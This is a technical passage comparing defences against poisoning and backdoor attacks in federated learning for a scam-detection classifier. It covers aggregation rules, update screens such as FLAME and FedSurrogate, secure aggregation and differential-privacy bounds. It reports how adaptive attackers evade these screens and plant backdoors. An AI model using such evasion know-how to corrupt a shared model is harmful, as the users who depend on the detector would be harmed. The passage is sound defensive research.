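Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences includes all of these rules. The table gives averages over the seven attacks meant to cause particular wrong answers, when clients trained for several local passes per round. Each cell lists the figure for even data first, then the figure for uneven data.

| Rule | Accuracy on photographs | Attack success on photographs | Attack success on digits |
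|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.5%, 69.5% | 41.6%, 55.8% | 90.9%, 75.7% |
| Clipping | 67.4%, 70.1% | 53.2%, 58.3% | 91.0%, 68.3% |
| Median | 76.1%, 74.3% | 51.6%, 59.2% | 59.4%, 49.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2%, 75.9% | 54.0%, 61.7% | 82.7%, 60.7% |
| Krum | 75.0%, 55.2% | 7.9%, 10.5% | 20.0%, 45.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 74.4%, 71.9% | 8.3%, 8.2% | 19.0%, 54.6% |
| FLTrust | 72.5%, 71.5% | 45.7%, 45.1% | 21.0%, 13.8% |

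No rule did well everywhere. Krum blocked most backdoors on the photographs, but it lowered accuracy by 20 points when the data was unevenly divided. Multi-Krum avoided most of that loss and was the best choice for photographs, but on unevenly divided digits it let more than half of the targeted inputs through. FLTrust gave good protection on digits but poor protection on photographs. Clipping, the median and the trimmed mean gave little protection against backdoors on either dataset.

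Uneven data also weakened the protection against sabotage, which the guarantees are meant to cover. On digits, with one local training step per round, average accuracy under eight sabotage attacks was 92% for the median and 70% for Krum when the data was even. With uneven data, the median fell to 52% and Krum to 46%, about the same as the 47% for plain averaging. Accuracy stayed high only with FLTrust, at 88%.

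### Why one kind of defence leaves a gap

In "Hammer and Anvil", Fenaux and colleagues argue that limiting outlying updates (the "anvil") misses faint backdoors, while retraining the combined model on trusted data (the "hammer") misses strong ones. The anvil stops every backdoor whose updates differ from the honest ones by more than some distance δ₁, and the hammer erases every backdoor whose updates differ by less than some distance δ₂.

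Using both defences leaves only the range between δ₂ and δ₁, which is empty if δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁. The researchers conjecture that some pairs of defences make it empty, and their experiments support this but do not prove it.

For the hammer, they adapted an existing retraining method that varies the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is. The original version often destroyed federated models, so they clipped its training steps. They paired it with six anvils and tested each pair against their fully informed attacker. They designed attacks on 13 defences but tested only the seven in the table. They divided the photographs evenly among 20 clients.

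| Defence | Hostile clients needed without retraining | Hostile clients needed with retraining | Attack success with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME (grouping, clipping and noise) | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% |
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 84.7% |
| The same, repeated ten times | 2 | 2 | 94.3% |
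| Retraining alone | 1 | – | – |

The success rates in the first three rows are for eight hostile clients, the most that the researchers tried. They describe these three pairs as undefeated, but they appear to count a defence as broken only when the attack success rate passes 50%. The pair with Multi-Metrics still let through 35.5% of the targeted inputs. Simpler attacks that did not adapt to the defence succeeded only 3% to 4% of the time, except for one that reached 21.7% against the pair with Krum.

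Dividing the data unevenly changed the results little. The three pairs limited the attack's success rate to between 12.6% and 37.9% on unevenly divided photographs, and to between 11.7% and 37.1% on digits. On evenly divided photographs, models trained with the pairs were 75% to 80% accurate, compared with 85% for the undefended model under the same number of attackers.

Retraining also poses a risk to minorities, because it pulls the model towards whatever the trusted dataset contains. If that dataset lacks a language, retraining could weaken what the model learned about that language from its clients. Fenaux and colleagues drew their trusted examples from the same source as the test data, so their experiments could not reveal this risk, and they tested only images.

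### A rule for phones and a rule for institutions

Clipping suits a device federation best. The other rules require the server to see each update, and Krum must also compare every pair, or 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 phones. Clipping can work with secure aggregation, because cryptographic methods let a phone prove that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. Clipping also lets phones with unusual messages keep some influence.

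Clipping's failures in these tests matter less for phones, provided the operator can keep out fake clients, because four hostile clients out of 20 is a far larger share than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic among phones. Clipping should be used with equal or capped weights for client updates. Retraining on a trusted dataset is a sensible addition because it needs only the combined model, but the dataset must cover the scams the filter is supposed to catch and the languages they are written in.

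Small federations of institutions have fewer options. Krum needs at least five members to tolerate one hostile member, so three banks cannot use it. With three banks, trimming one value from each end leaves only the median, which excludes outlying values from a bank that is alone in seeing a new fraud. Comparing updates with a trusted dataset is the better choice here because it does not depend on a majority. The coordinator would need confirmed cases of every important kind of fraud, and should treat a low trust score as a reason to question that bank before discarding its update. A federation of about 20 members could combine Multi-Krum with retraining, although Fenaux and colleagues tested retraining only with Krum.

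If the Korean model does consist of decision trees, the institute would instead have to test each bank's trees on cases it trusts before adding them to the shared model.

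## Decide whether individual updates can be inspected

The aggregation rules in the previous section limit or exclude unusual updates while combining them. With screening, the server first inspects each client's update and removes those that look hostile, then combines the rest. To do this, the server needs access to individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Whether screening justifies the loss of privacy depends on how many hostile updates it catches and how many honest ones it discards.

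### What the server compares

The most common screens compare updates geometrically. An update is a long list of numbers, so it has a length and a direction, and a hostile update may stand out in either. FLAME (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) is one such screen.

Other screens examine how each client's model behaves. Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) object that most earlier defences merely exclude models that deviate from the rest. Their method, *DeepSight*, inspects the models' internals and their responses to auxiliary inputs. It also uses clipping to limit the effect of any poisoned models it misses, so it does not have to find them all.

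FLDetector predicts each client's next model from earlier rounds and flags clients that repeatedly depart from the prediction. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) explains that honest clients calculate their updates with the prescribed algorithm, so those updates follow a consistent course, while fabricated ones may not. The paper also points out that FLDetector fundamentally cannot detect a client that follows the algorithm but trains on false labels. It would therefore give a scam filter trained on user reports no protection against false ones. FLDetector also needs clients to take part repeatedly, and most phones take part only once.

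In *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023), participants test models on their own data before the server uses them, so the server needs no clean dataset. This could suit a scam detector, because some clients will have received scams that the server has no examples of. But if only a few clients have received them, most of those testing a model will find nothing wrong with it.

### FLAME step by step

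Suppose 20 clients take part in a round and four of them are hostile. FLAME then proceeds as follows.

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of client models, 190 pairs in all. It uses the cosine distance, cᵢⱼ = 1 − (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) / (‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖), where Wᵢ is the list of parameters from client i. The distance is 0 for two models that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. Multiplying a model's parameters by a constant does not change it.
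2. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for a dense group that contains more than half of the clients, here at least 11. The server drops every client outside the group.
3. The server measures how far each of the 20 models has moved from the previous shared model and takes the median of these lengths, S. It shortens any remaining update that is longer than S.
4. The server averages the remaining updates with equal weights.
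5. The server adds random noise to every parameter, with standard deviation σ = λS. The factor λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) comes from differential privacy, where smaller values of ε and δ mean more noise.

Some earlier screens always sorted clients into two groups and discarded the smaller one, which removed honest clients even when nobody was attacking. An attacker could also plant several different backdoors at once so that some hostile clients were grouped with the honest ones. FLAME avoids these problems by treating each update that doesn't fit the main group as a separate outlier. Its length limit S is the median update length, so it falls as honest updates get shorter during training. As long as most clients are honest, the median stays within the range of honest lengths.

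Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that clustering cannot catch every backdoored model, since an attacker controls both the direction and the length of its updates. They use clustering to remove the strongest backdoors, clipping to limit enlarged updates, and noise to erase backdoors in updates that resemble honest ones. Their proof that the noise works covers only linear models, and their evidence for neural networks is experimental.

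### Recent detection results

Backdoors tend to concentrate in a few layers, the successive stages in which a neural network processes its input. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares only the five layers in which the clients' updates differ most in direction. The server uses those layers to cluster the clients into trusted and suspected groups, then reviews both groups with scores that accumulate over several rounds. It can readmit a client it wrongly suspected or expel one it wrongly trusted. It then replaces the suspicious layers of each flagged client with those of the most similar trusted client, and gives the result a weight of 0.3 instead of 1.

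Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate on four image datasets, each divided unevenly among 20 clients, four of them hostile. All the clients took part in every round. FedSurrogate caught 98.8% to 100% of the hostile updates, flagged 1.1% to 9.1% of the honest ones and kept the attack success rate below 2.1%. Accuracy was at most 3.2 percentage points lower than with plain averaging.

In the same tests, FLAME also caught nearly every hostile update but flagged about 32% of the honest ones, probably because of its minimum group size. FLAME can keep as few as 11 of the 20 clients, the smallest possible majority. If it keeps only 11 and all of them are honest, it discards five of the 16 honest clients, or 31%.

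FedSurrogate did worse against an attack that altered only the few layers most important to the backdoor. On photographs in ten classes, detection fell to 95.5% and false alarms rose to 16.4%. With 40% of the clients hostile, the backdoor worked 15% of the time, and with 45% hostile, it worked 75% of the time. The researchers chose the main threshold by comparing results from photograph tests in which they knew which clients were hostile. False alarms in those tests ranged from 24.7% at the lowest setting to 3.7% at the chosen one. An operator, who does not know which clients are hostile, can tune the threshold this way only in a simulation. The paper describes high scores as a sign of honesty, but its procedure readmits clients with low scores, so anyone adopting the method should check the published code.

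Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, judge clients by their models' errors on artificial data. Their method, SafeFL, saves the shared model after each of the first 25 to 30 rounds, and in those rounds it keeps only the largest cluster of clients. The server then constructs 100 artificial examples so that training on them reproduces the changes between the saved models. In later rounds it runs every client's model on these examples, groups the clients by the size of their errors and keeps the largest group.

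The comparison below covers five image datasets, 100 to 400 clients and six attacks, two of which were general sabotage. It also includes a no-attack case with only honest clients. In the attacks, 30% of clients were hostile and poisoned every round, so a screen that flagged nobody would have classified 70% of clients correctly.

| Screen | Honest clients flagged with no attack | Clients classified correctly under attack |
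|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 35% to 44% | 70% to 90% |
| FLDetector | 32% to 48% | 69% to 100% |
| DeepSight | 0% to 8% | 72% to 94% |
| SafeFL, clustering version | 0% to 2% | 94% to 100% |

SafeFL's lead is less certain than it looks in the table, because parts of the paper contradict each other. A second version of SafeFL flags every client whose error is above the median, which is half of the clients in each round, so it should classify about 50% of clients correctly when all are honest. The paper reports 92% to 99%. The rates for false alarms and missed attackers also match the overall results only if the two columns are swapped. The swap matters little for the clustering version, because neither rate exceeds 10%.

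SafeFL would have more trouble detecting a narrow blind spot. The 100 artificial examples reflect what the model learned in general, so a model that classifies one scam campaign as harmless might make no more errors on them than an honest client's model.

The evidence on FLShield conflicts. Kabir and colleagues report that it stopped various poisoning and backdoor attacks, including one by an attacker who knew the defence. Abacha and colleagues found that it caught only 6% to 33% of hostile updates in 11 of 12 settings. They blame uneven data, but a backdoor still worked 97% of the time against FLShield on evenly divided photographs, so uneven data cannot be the whole explanation. Either these attacks defeat FLShield or Abacha and colleagues did not reproduce it properly.

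FLAME's results vary just as much. It held backdoor success rates to about 2% or less in Abacha and colleagues' tests, but Fenaux and colleagues broke it with two hostile clients out of 20 when the attacker knew every honest update. A high detection rate against standard attacks is weak evidence that a defense will catch an attacker who designs updates to pass the screen.

### Why most flags are wrong when attackers are rare

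Researchers usually test screens for malicious updates with 20% or 30% of the clients hostile. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1% for federated learning across phones, and at that share most of the clients that even a good screen flags are honest.

Take a round of 1,000 clients with one hostile client, and a screen that catches 90% of hostile updates and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average it flags 0.9 hostile clients and 999 × 0.05 ≈ 50 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. In general, if h is the hostile share, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

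hd / (hd + (1 − h)f).

| Hostile clients among 1,000 | Hostile clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |

At its best, FedSurrogate caught every hostile client and wrongly flagged 1.1% of honest ones. If one client in 1,000 were hostile, that would still mean about 11 wrong flags for each right one. With the same share of hostile clients, a detector that caught 90% of them would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half its flags to be right.

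The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the operator does with it. Dropping 50 honest updates out of 1,000 for one round does little harm if the screen picks them at random. Banning flagged clients is more harmful, because an honest member of a permanent federation with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round has only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 rounds without one. Dou and colleagues therefore ignore a flagged client's update for that round without removing the client.

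Missed updates also accumulate over training. If one hostile client takes part in each of 500 rounds, a screen that catches 90% of hostile updates still lets about 50 into the model.

### Why uneven data raises false alarms

In practice, false alarms fall mainly on honest clients with unusual data. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 phones belong to people who write in a rare dialect. If the screen keeps 99% of the other phones' updates but only 19% of theirs, the overall retention rate, the share of updates that survive screening, is still 95%. The model would learn little about the dialect, and someone checking only the overall rate would not notice.

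An honest client's labels can also make it look like an attacker. Jia and colleagues found that clients with many examples of the attacker's chosen answer push the model towards that answer, as hostile clients do. In a scam filter, the attacker's chosen answer is "harmless", and a phone that receives almost no scams has mostly examples with that label.

Dou and colleagues tested an extreme case in which each client had pictures from only three of ten classes. FLAME classified a smaller share of clients correctly under all six attacks, with the range falling from 77–89% to 67–81%. When Abacha and colleagues tested FLAME on ten classes of photographs, it was 3.6 points less accurate than plain averaging with even data and 6.8 points less accurate with uneven data. Some of that loss comes from the noise FLAME adds.

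The attacker-free trial that measures how much an aggregation rule harms minority groups also works for screens, but it should measure the share of each group's updates that the screen keeps instead of recall. If the screen repeatedly excludes a group, the classifier will develop an accidental blind spot for that group. Loosening the screen to readmit the group also makes it easier for an attacker who imitates the group to get through.

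### When the server sees only a sum

Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose three phones have updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 10. Each pair shares a secret number, which one phone adds and the other subtracts. With secret numbers of 5, 2 and 4, the phones might send 0.9 + 5 + 2 = 7.9, 1.0 − 5 + 4 = 0 and 10 − 2 − 4 = 4. The server adds these and gets 11.9, the correct sum, but it cannot detect that one of the updates was 10. Real systems draw the secret numbers from a very large range, so a masked value reveals nothing about the original.

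None of the screens described above can work on the sum alone, because the server has no individual updates to compare, no individual model to test and no record of what each client sent earlier.

### Proofs, small groups and trusted hardware

The server can still check that a hidden update's length does not exceed the limit if the client sends a zero-knowledge proof with it. Such a proof shows that the update meets the limit without revealing anything else about it. The server rejects any update without a valid proof, so an attacker cannot skip clipping by altering the app.

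A length proof shows only that an update is small. A phone that trains on false labels can still send a harmful update of ordinary length with a valid proof. In Dao and colleagues' tests, clipping did little against hostile updates of ordinary length, and a proof that clients have clipped their updates would do no better.

Proofs can in principle cover any test that a client can run on its own update, such as whether it points in roughly the same direction as a public reference. They cannot easily cover comparisons with other clients' secret updates. Proofs also take more work as the number of parameters grows, which would be a heavy burden on a phone training a 172-million-parameter model. In *SMTFL*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2025) criticise EIFFeL, a system that combines private updates with integrity checks, for its high complexity, although they are promoting an alternative.

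Their alternative is to inspect clients in groups of three, which the server changes every round. One member splits its update into two random-looking parts and gives one part to each of the others. The members add their contributions together under masks that the server can remove only from the total, so the server learns the group's sum. It then measures how the sum affects the shared model's accuracy. If accuracy falls by more than a set amount, all three members lose a point, and the server excludes clients whose scores fall too low. Because the groups change, an honest client that shares a group with an attacker once can recover.

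In tests with 150 clients, a quarter of them hostile, Zhao and colleagues identified over 95% of the hostile clients and wrongly flagged at most 5% of the honest ones. With a quarter of clients hostile, an honest client has a 44% chance (1 − 0.75²) that at least one of the two others in its group is an attacker. If only 0.1% of clients are hostile, that chance falls to 0.2%, so honest phones would be much less likely to come under suspicion because of an attacker in their group.

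These tests used reversed labels, random updates and adversarial examples as attacks, and the researchers measured the damage by the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged would not lower its group's score. The server also needs labelled examples to measure accuracy, and these would have to include the targeted scam to catch the backdoor.

Groups of three provide limited privacy because the server can isolate one client's update if the other two members help it. Zhao and colleagues argue that honest clients would refuse because helping would expose their own updates. But a hostile client that sends invented updates has nothing to lose. The proposed remedy is for the server to punish such clients, but the server would be part of the conspiracy. Larger groups would hide each client better but would also dilute the effect of a hostile update on the group's result.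 Key management is another obstacle for phones because every client gives a share of its secret key to every other client. This requires 22,350 shares for 150 clients and about a trillion for a million phones.

Trusted hardware allows the widest range of checks. A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps its memory hidden even from the machine's owner. Clients verify which program is running in the enclave before sending it their encrypted updates. The program can run FLAME or any other screen and release only the combined result. Clients must trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody extracts the enclave's secrets. Large models may also be slow to process there.

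Nguyen and colleagues avoid special hardware by running FLAME under secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate on concealed pieces of the updates and no party sees a whole update. But with 1,000 clients and 172 million parameters, comparing every pair of updates takes about 86 trillion multiplications per round, and each multiplication requires far more computation under encryption than without it.

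Both approaches protect privacy without making the screen itself more accurate. Its false alarms and the backdoors it misses remain the same.

### Privacy from the server or the ability to screen

Giving up secure aggregation puts the privacy of training data at risk. Zhao and colleagues reconstructed recognisable training images from unprotected updates. A scam detector trains on private messages, so the risk of a similar reconstruction is a strong reason to hide updates from the server.

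For a large federation of phones, secure aggregation is usually the better choice. Hostile clients should be rare if identity checks work, so most of the updates a screen flagged would come from honest phones. Few phones return often enough to build up a record. The operator can still limit each phone's influence by requiring proof that its update is within a length limit and by weighting all updates equally. It has to look for blind spots in the finished model, because secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

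A federation of about 20 institutions has more reason to inspect updates than a federation of phones. One hostile member is 5% of the total, the same members take part in every round, and staff can investigate a flagged update by calling the institution that sent it. If contracts or bank secrecy rule out open inspection, an enclave is also more practical here than among phones, because the 20 members can jointly audit the program it runs.

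With three banks, secure aggregation protects the members from the coordinator but gives them little protection from one another. A bank that knows the combined update can subtract its own contribution to get the sum of the other two, and two banks that cooperate can work out the third's exactly. Screening by majority is also weak, since FLAME would need only two similar banks to form a group and could discard the third every round. Checking each bank's contribution against confirmed fraud cases remains the better choice, but the coordinator must see the individual updates to do it. The banks should therefore agree on who may see the updates and how long the coordinator keeps them.

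## Work out how much protection differential privacy gives

Differential privacy limits how much any single participant can change the model, so the server does not have to tell hostile updates from honest ones. It is designed to stop the finished model from revealing much about one person's data, but a person whose data barely affects the model also has little ability to poison it. Operators usually express the strength of the protection as a number, ε (epsilon). How much protection a given ε provides against a backdoor depends on whether it covers one record or all of a client's data, and on how many clients the attacker controls.

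### What epsilon and delta mean

Training involves chance, for example in which clients the server samples and what noise it adds, so the same data can produce many different models. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for any two collections of data D and D′ that differ in one unit, and for any set E of possible models:

Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ

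E could be the set of models that miss most of a certain scam campaign. The formula then limits how much one unit of data can raise the chance that training produces such a model. The chance can rise by a factor of at most about 1.11 with ε = 0.1, 2.7 with ε = 1, 20 with ε = 3 and almost 3,000 with ε = 8.

Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. With δ = 0.001, a procedure could let an attacker choose the model once in a thousand runs and still satisfy the definition. Operators therefore try to keep δ well below one divided by the number of clients.

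### One record or a whole client

The unit that differential privacy protects can be one labelled message (record-level privacy) or everything that one client contributes (client-level privacy). *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes client-level privacy as the common choice for phones and record-level privacy as better suited to institutions, which want to protect each customer's data.

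A client-level guarantee covers a phone that mislabels all its messages or sends an altered update. A record-level guarantee limits the effect of only one false label, so a client with 100 false labels counts as 100 false records. The record-level guarantee fails if the attacker alters the client's software.

The noise can come from the clients or from the server. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro compared the two in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. In their version of local noise, each client limits the influence of every training example and adds noise while it trains, which gives record-level privacy. With central noise, the server clips each client's whole update and adds noise to the sum, which gives client-level privacy. Clients must then trust the server with their updates, unless secure aggregation hides the updates and a proof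 that each update is short enough replaces the server's clipping.

### How clipping and noise limit a client

With central noise, a training round has four steps.

1. The server picks m clients at random.
2. It clips every update to a maximum length M.
3. It adds the updates together and adds random noise to every parameter of the sum, with standard deviation σM.
4. It divides the result by m and adds it to the model.

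As a formula, with Δₖ′ for the clipped update of client k and N(0, σ²M²) for the noise:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/m) · (Σ Δₖ′ + N(0, σ²M²))

In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, M was 0.7 and σ was 1.8. A hostile client could move the sum by at most 0.7 in a direction of its choice, but the noise typically moved the sum by 1.26 forward or backward along that direction, so the attacker could not rely on a single update having any effect.

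Noise hides repeated pushes less well than a single push, because pushes in the same direction add up while the noise partly cancels and grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. If honest updates did nothing to counteract the pushes, a client that pushed in each of three rounds would move the sum by 3M, against noise of about 3.1M. After 300 rounds, the pushes would total 300M and the noise about 31M. ε therefore has to cover the whole of training, and it grows with every round unless the operator adds more noise. Random sampling slows the growth, since a client that takes part in a tenth of the 300 rounds can push by only 30M in total.

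Sun and colleagues used the same method when they added mild noise after clipping, but Naseri and colleagues point out that its ε becomes very large over all training rounds.

Hiding one client takes the same amount of noise whether a round has three clients or a thousand. Honest updates that agree can add up to 1,000M across a thousand phones, far more than noise of 1.8M, but only to 3M across three banks. Strong client-level privacy is therefore much more practical for phones than for a few banks.

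### How the guarantee weakens when clients collude

Suppose 0.1% of training runs would produce a bad model without any attacker, and the operator has a client-level guarantee with ε = 1 and a negligible δ. If one hostile client joins, the guarantee limits the chance of a bad model to 0.1% × e, or 0.27%. A second hostile client changes the federation by one more client, so the limit rises by another factor of e. With k hostile clients, the limit is e^(kε) times the original 0.1%.

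The table gives the largest chance of a bad model that the bound allows. A dash means the formula gives more than 100%, so the bound is useless.

| Hostile clients | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% | 2.0% | – |
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.74% | 40% | – |
| 5 | 0.16% | 14.8% | – | – |
| 7 | 0.20% | – | – | – |
| 100 | – | – | – | – |

The bound is a worst case that holds for every possible attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. Five hostile clients would succeed at most 14.8% of the time, and the true chance might be barely above 0.1%. An attack by seven clients may well fail, but the bound no longer gives any reason to expect that.

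In a federation of a million phones, 100 clients are hostile even if an attacker controls only 0.01% of them. Keeping the bound at 14.8% against that many hostile clients would require an ε of 0.05.

Three details can make the bound weaker than it looks:

- Delta also grows with the number of hostile clients. The full formula adds δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1), which for five clients and ε = 1 is 86 times δ. A δ of 0.00001 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the 0.0029 that Xie and colleagues used with 200 clients would add 25 points.
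- Many guarantees define a change as adding or removing one client. An attacker who takes over an honest phone makes two changes, because an honest client leaves and a hostile one joins.
- The starting chance may be far above 0.1%. If honest training already produces a blind spot for a rare dialect in 30% of runs, the formula gives 82% for one hostile client and more than 100% for two.

### Local and central noise in experiments

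Naseri and colleagues tested how well both kinds of noise stop backdoors. They used handwritten digits from 2,400 clients, photographs divided among 100 clients, and tweets from 660,120 accounts. The model sorted the tweets into positive and negative. Training lasted 300 rounds, with one attacker in each. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Task | Noise | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
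|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 88% | 92% |
| Digits | Local, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Digits | Local, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Digits | Central, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Digits | Central, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Photographs | None | 90% | 84% |
| Photographs | Local, ε = 2.5 | 10% | 67% |
| Photographs | Local, ε = 7 | 43% | 79% |
| Photographs | Central, ε = 2.8 | 8% | 78% |
| Photographs | Central, ε = 6 | 48% | 82% |
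| Tweets | None | 95% | 80% |
| Tweets | Local, ε = 1.9 | 20% | 58% |
| Tweets | Central, ε = 2.2 | 15% | 55% |

Central noise usually gave the better combination of protection and accuracy. However, the ε values for the two kinds of noise are not comparable, because one kind protects individual records and the other protects whole clients.

The tweets are the closest match to a moderation task, and on them the loss of accuracy was too large to accept. Guessing between two possible answers is right about half the time, so a classifier with 55% accuracy has learned almost nothing. Clipping alone left accuracy at about 80%, but the backdoor still worked 43% of the time.

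The tests were severe in one respect, because the attacker took part in every round. For the tweets, the server sampled about 99 accounts per round, so an attacker would need to control roughly 1% of all accounts, or 6,700, to average one per round. That is ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false data from phones. The results also don't test the bound for a single client, because the calculation of ε assumes that clients are selected at random, and no randomly selected client would take part in every round.

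More attackers weakened the protection. In a federation training a digit classifier, where all 100 clients took part in every round and ten were hostile, central noise with ε = 3 lowered the attack's success rate from 67% to 20%, but it also lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. On the tweets, with 30% of the accounts hostile, the backdoor still worked about 35% of the time under central noise.

With local noise, unlike central noise, a client that controls its own software can skip the noise while honest clients keep adding it. In Naseri and colleagues' tests, this made the backdoor more successful than it was with no privacy protection. They explain that privacy restricts what honest clients can learn and send, so a client that ignores the restriction has more influence. Local noise can therefore help against false reports from genuine apps, but it may help an attacker who has broken into the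 app.

### What a certificate promises

Xie and colleagues used the group bound to certify robustness. Each certificate is a proof that the label predicted for a particular input would stay the same whatever updates a certain number of hostile clients sent during training. This holds only if the server clips the updates and adds the noise.

The prediction in question is an average over many models trained independently on the same data. Let F₁ be the average confidence in the top label and F₂ the average confidence in the runner-up. The certificate covers any number of hostile clients below

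K = (1 / 2ε) · ln[(F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

The formula includes the 2 because hostile clients could lower the confidence in the right label and raise the confidence in the wrong one at the same time. If δ is negligible, K is ln(F₁/F₂) / (2ε). For a detector with two labels, the protection then covers the following number of hostile clients.

| Average confidence that a message is harmful | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
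|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Borderline messages get no certificate at any of these settings. At ε = 3, a message gets a certificate against even one hostile client only if the average confidence exceeds 99.75%.

More privacy does not always allow a larger certificate. A smaller ε increases K directly, but the extra noise makes the models less confident, which reduces K. In experiments that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, Xie and colleagues could certify protection against the largest number of hostile clients, about four out of 200, at ε = 0.63. Accuracy there was 97.4%, compared with 99.7% without noise. Their large δ partly limited this number, since they could not have certified protection against five at that setting even with perfectly confident models. When they classified tweets from 805 accounts as positive or negative, the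 largest certificate came at an ε of about 0.22, where accuracy was roughly 55%, compared with 64% without noise.

In a separate test on photographs of aeroplanes and birds, coverage falls quickly as the number of hostile clients rises. The last four columns give the share of test images that the models classified correctly and with a certificate against the number of hostile clients in the column heading, out of 200 clients.

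| ε | Accuracy without an attack | 2 hostile | 3 hostile | 5 hostile | 10 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88.1% | 17.7% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 87.4% | 28.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.53 | 86.5% | 37.8% | 11.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 85.2% | 48.5% | 21.9% | 0.4% | 0% |

The four attacks tested did much less damage than the certificates allow for. With ten hostile clients, no image had a certificate, but accuracy stayed above 82% under every attack.

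These tasks are easy, and the models trained for only a few rounds. The photograph models started from a model already trained on similar pictures. A phone model typically needs at least 500 rounds, so it would need far more noise, or far more clients per round, to reach the same ε. Certificates also covered fewer hostile clients when the data was uneven, as it is in almost any safety classifier.

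A certified label can still be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that poisoning has not changed it. If a detector trained without poisoning confidently labels a scam as harmless, that mistake can still be certified. The certificate also applies to the average of many models, while most operators release only one. Training each additional model uses the private data again, which weakens users' privacy. Xie and colleagues calculate that 70 models with ε = 0.145 each have a total ε of 10.15, and that this certified protection against about four hostile clients at a confidence level of only 80%.

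They also derived a bound on an attack's success, measured by the poisoned model's error on the attacker's goal. If δ is negligible, reducing that error by a factor of τ takes at least ln(τ)/ε hostile clients. With ε = 0.5, a tenfold reduction would take at least five. This bound always improves with stronger privacy, because it doesn't require the model to be confident.

Later work calculates certificates more exactly. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces the single pair of ε and δ with a curve that gives the smallest δ for every ε, which avoids much of the looseness of multiplying ε by k. It also covers attackers who slightly change the input they want misclassified. Rose and Oprea's more general method, in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), covers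 these attackers too. Both methods count corrupted training examples in a central dataset, and neither provides a certificate against hostile clients that alter their updates.

### What the noise does to rare harmful content

Leonidou and colleagues measured how much client-level privacy reduced the performance of a detector of harmful tweets. They gave 100 tweets to each of 628 simulated clients and trained for 100 rounds with central noise. The AUC was about 85% without noise, 80% with ε = 5 and 75% with ε = 3. With ε = 1.5 it was 20% lower than without noise. At stricter settings training became unreliable, and four out of ten runs ended with an AUC between 10% and 30%, which is worse than guessing.

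At ε = 3, where the detector had already lost ten points, the group bound covers two hostile clients and fails for three.

Half of each client's tweets were harmful in this experiment, far more than a real user would see. None of these studies measured how noise affects recall on rare kinds of harm, but the loss there is probably larger. If 500 of the 1,000 phones in a round have received a common scam, their clipped updates can total as much as 500M in the direction that teaches the model to catch it. If only two phones have received a new scam, their updates can total at most 2M, which is about as large as the noise.

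The group bound also applies to honest clients. Suppose a model trained without any examples of a new scam has a 0.1% chance of learning to catch it. With ε = 1, five honest clients who report the scam can raise that chance to at most 14.8%. The same limit applies to five attackers who want the model to miss something. Any ε that restricts small hostile groups also restricts small honest ones. An operator can reduce the problem by sampling more clients per round, or by adding confirmed examples of rare scams from outside the federation.

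### Why a setting that protects users may not stop a backdoor

Differential privacy with a fairly large ε can be enough to stop somebody from using the model to learn about individual users. Naseri and colleagues tested an attack in which one of four clients tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. On a set of photographs, the attacker was right 75% of the time without protection, compared with 50% for guessing. Local noise with ε = 8.6 reduced this to 55%, and central noise with ε = 5.8 reduced it to 52%.

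In their backdoor tests, the attack still succeeded 38% to 48% of the time with an ε between 6 and 8. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the numbers of clients differed, but the reasons for the gap are general. An attacker chooses data or updates to influence the model as much as possible, while an ordinary user's data has no special influence. Users also need protection only as individuals, but an attacker can control several accounts, which weakens the guarantee. With ten accounts, an ε of 1 becomes an ε of 10.

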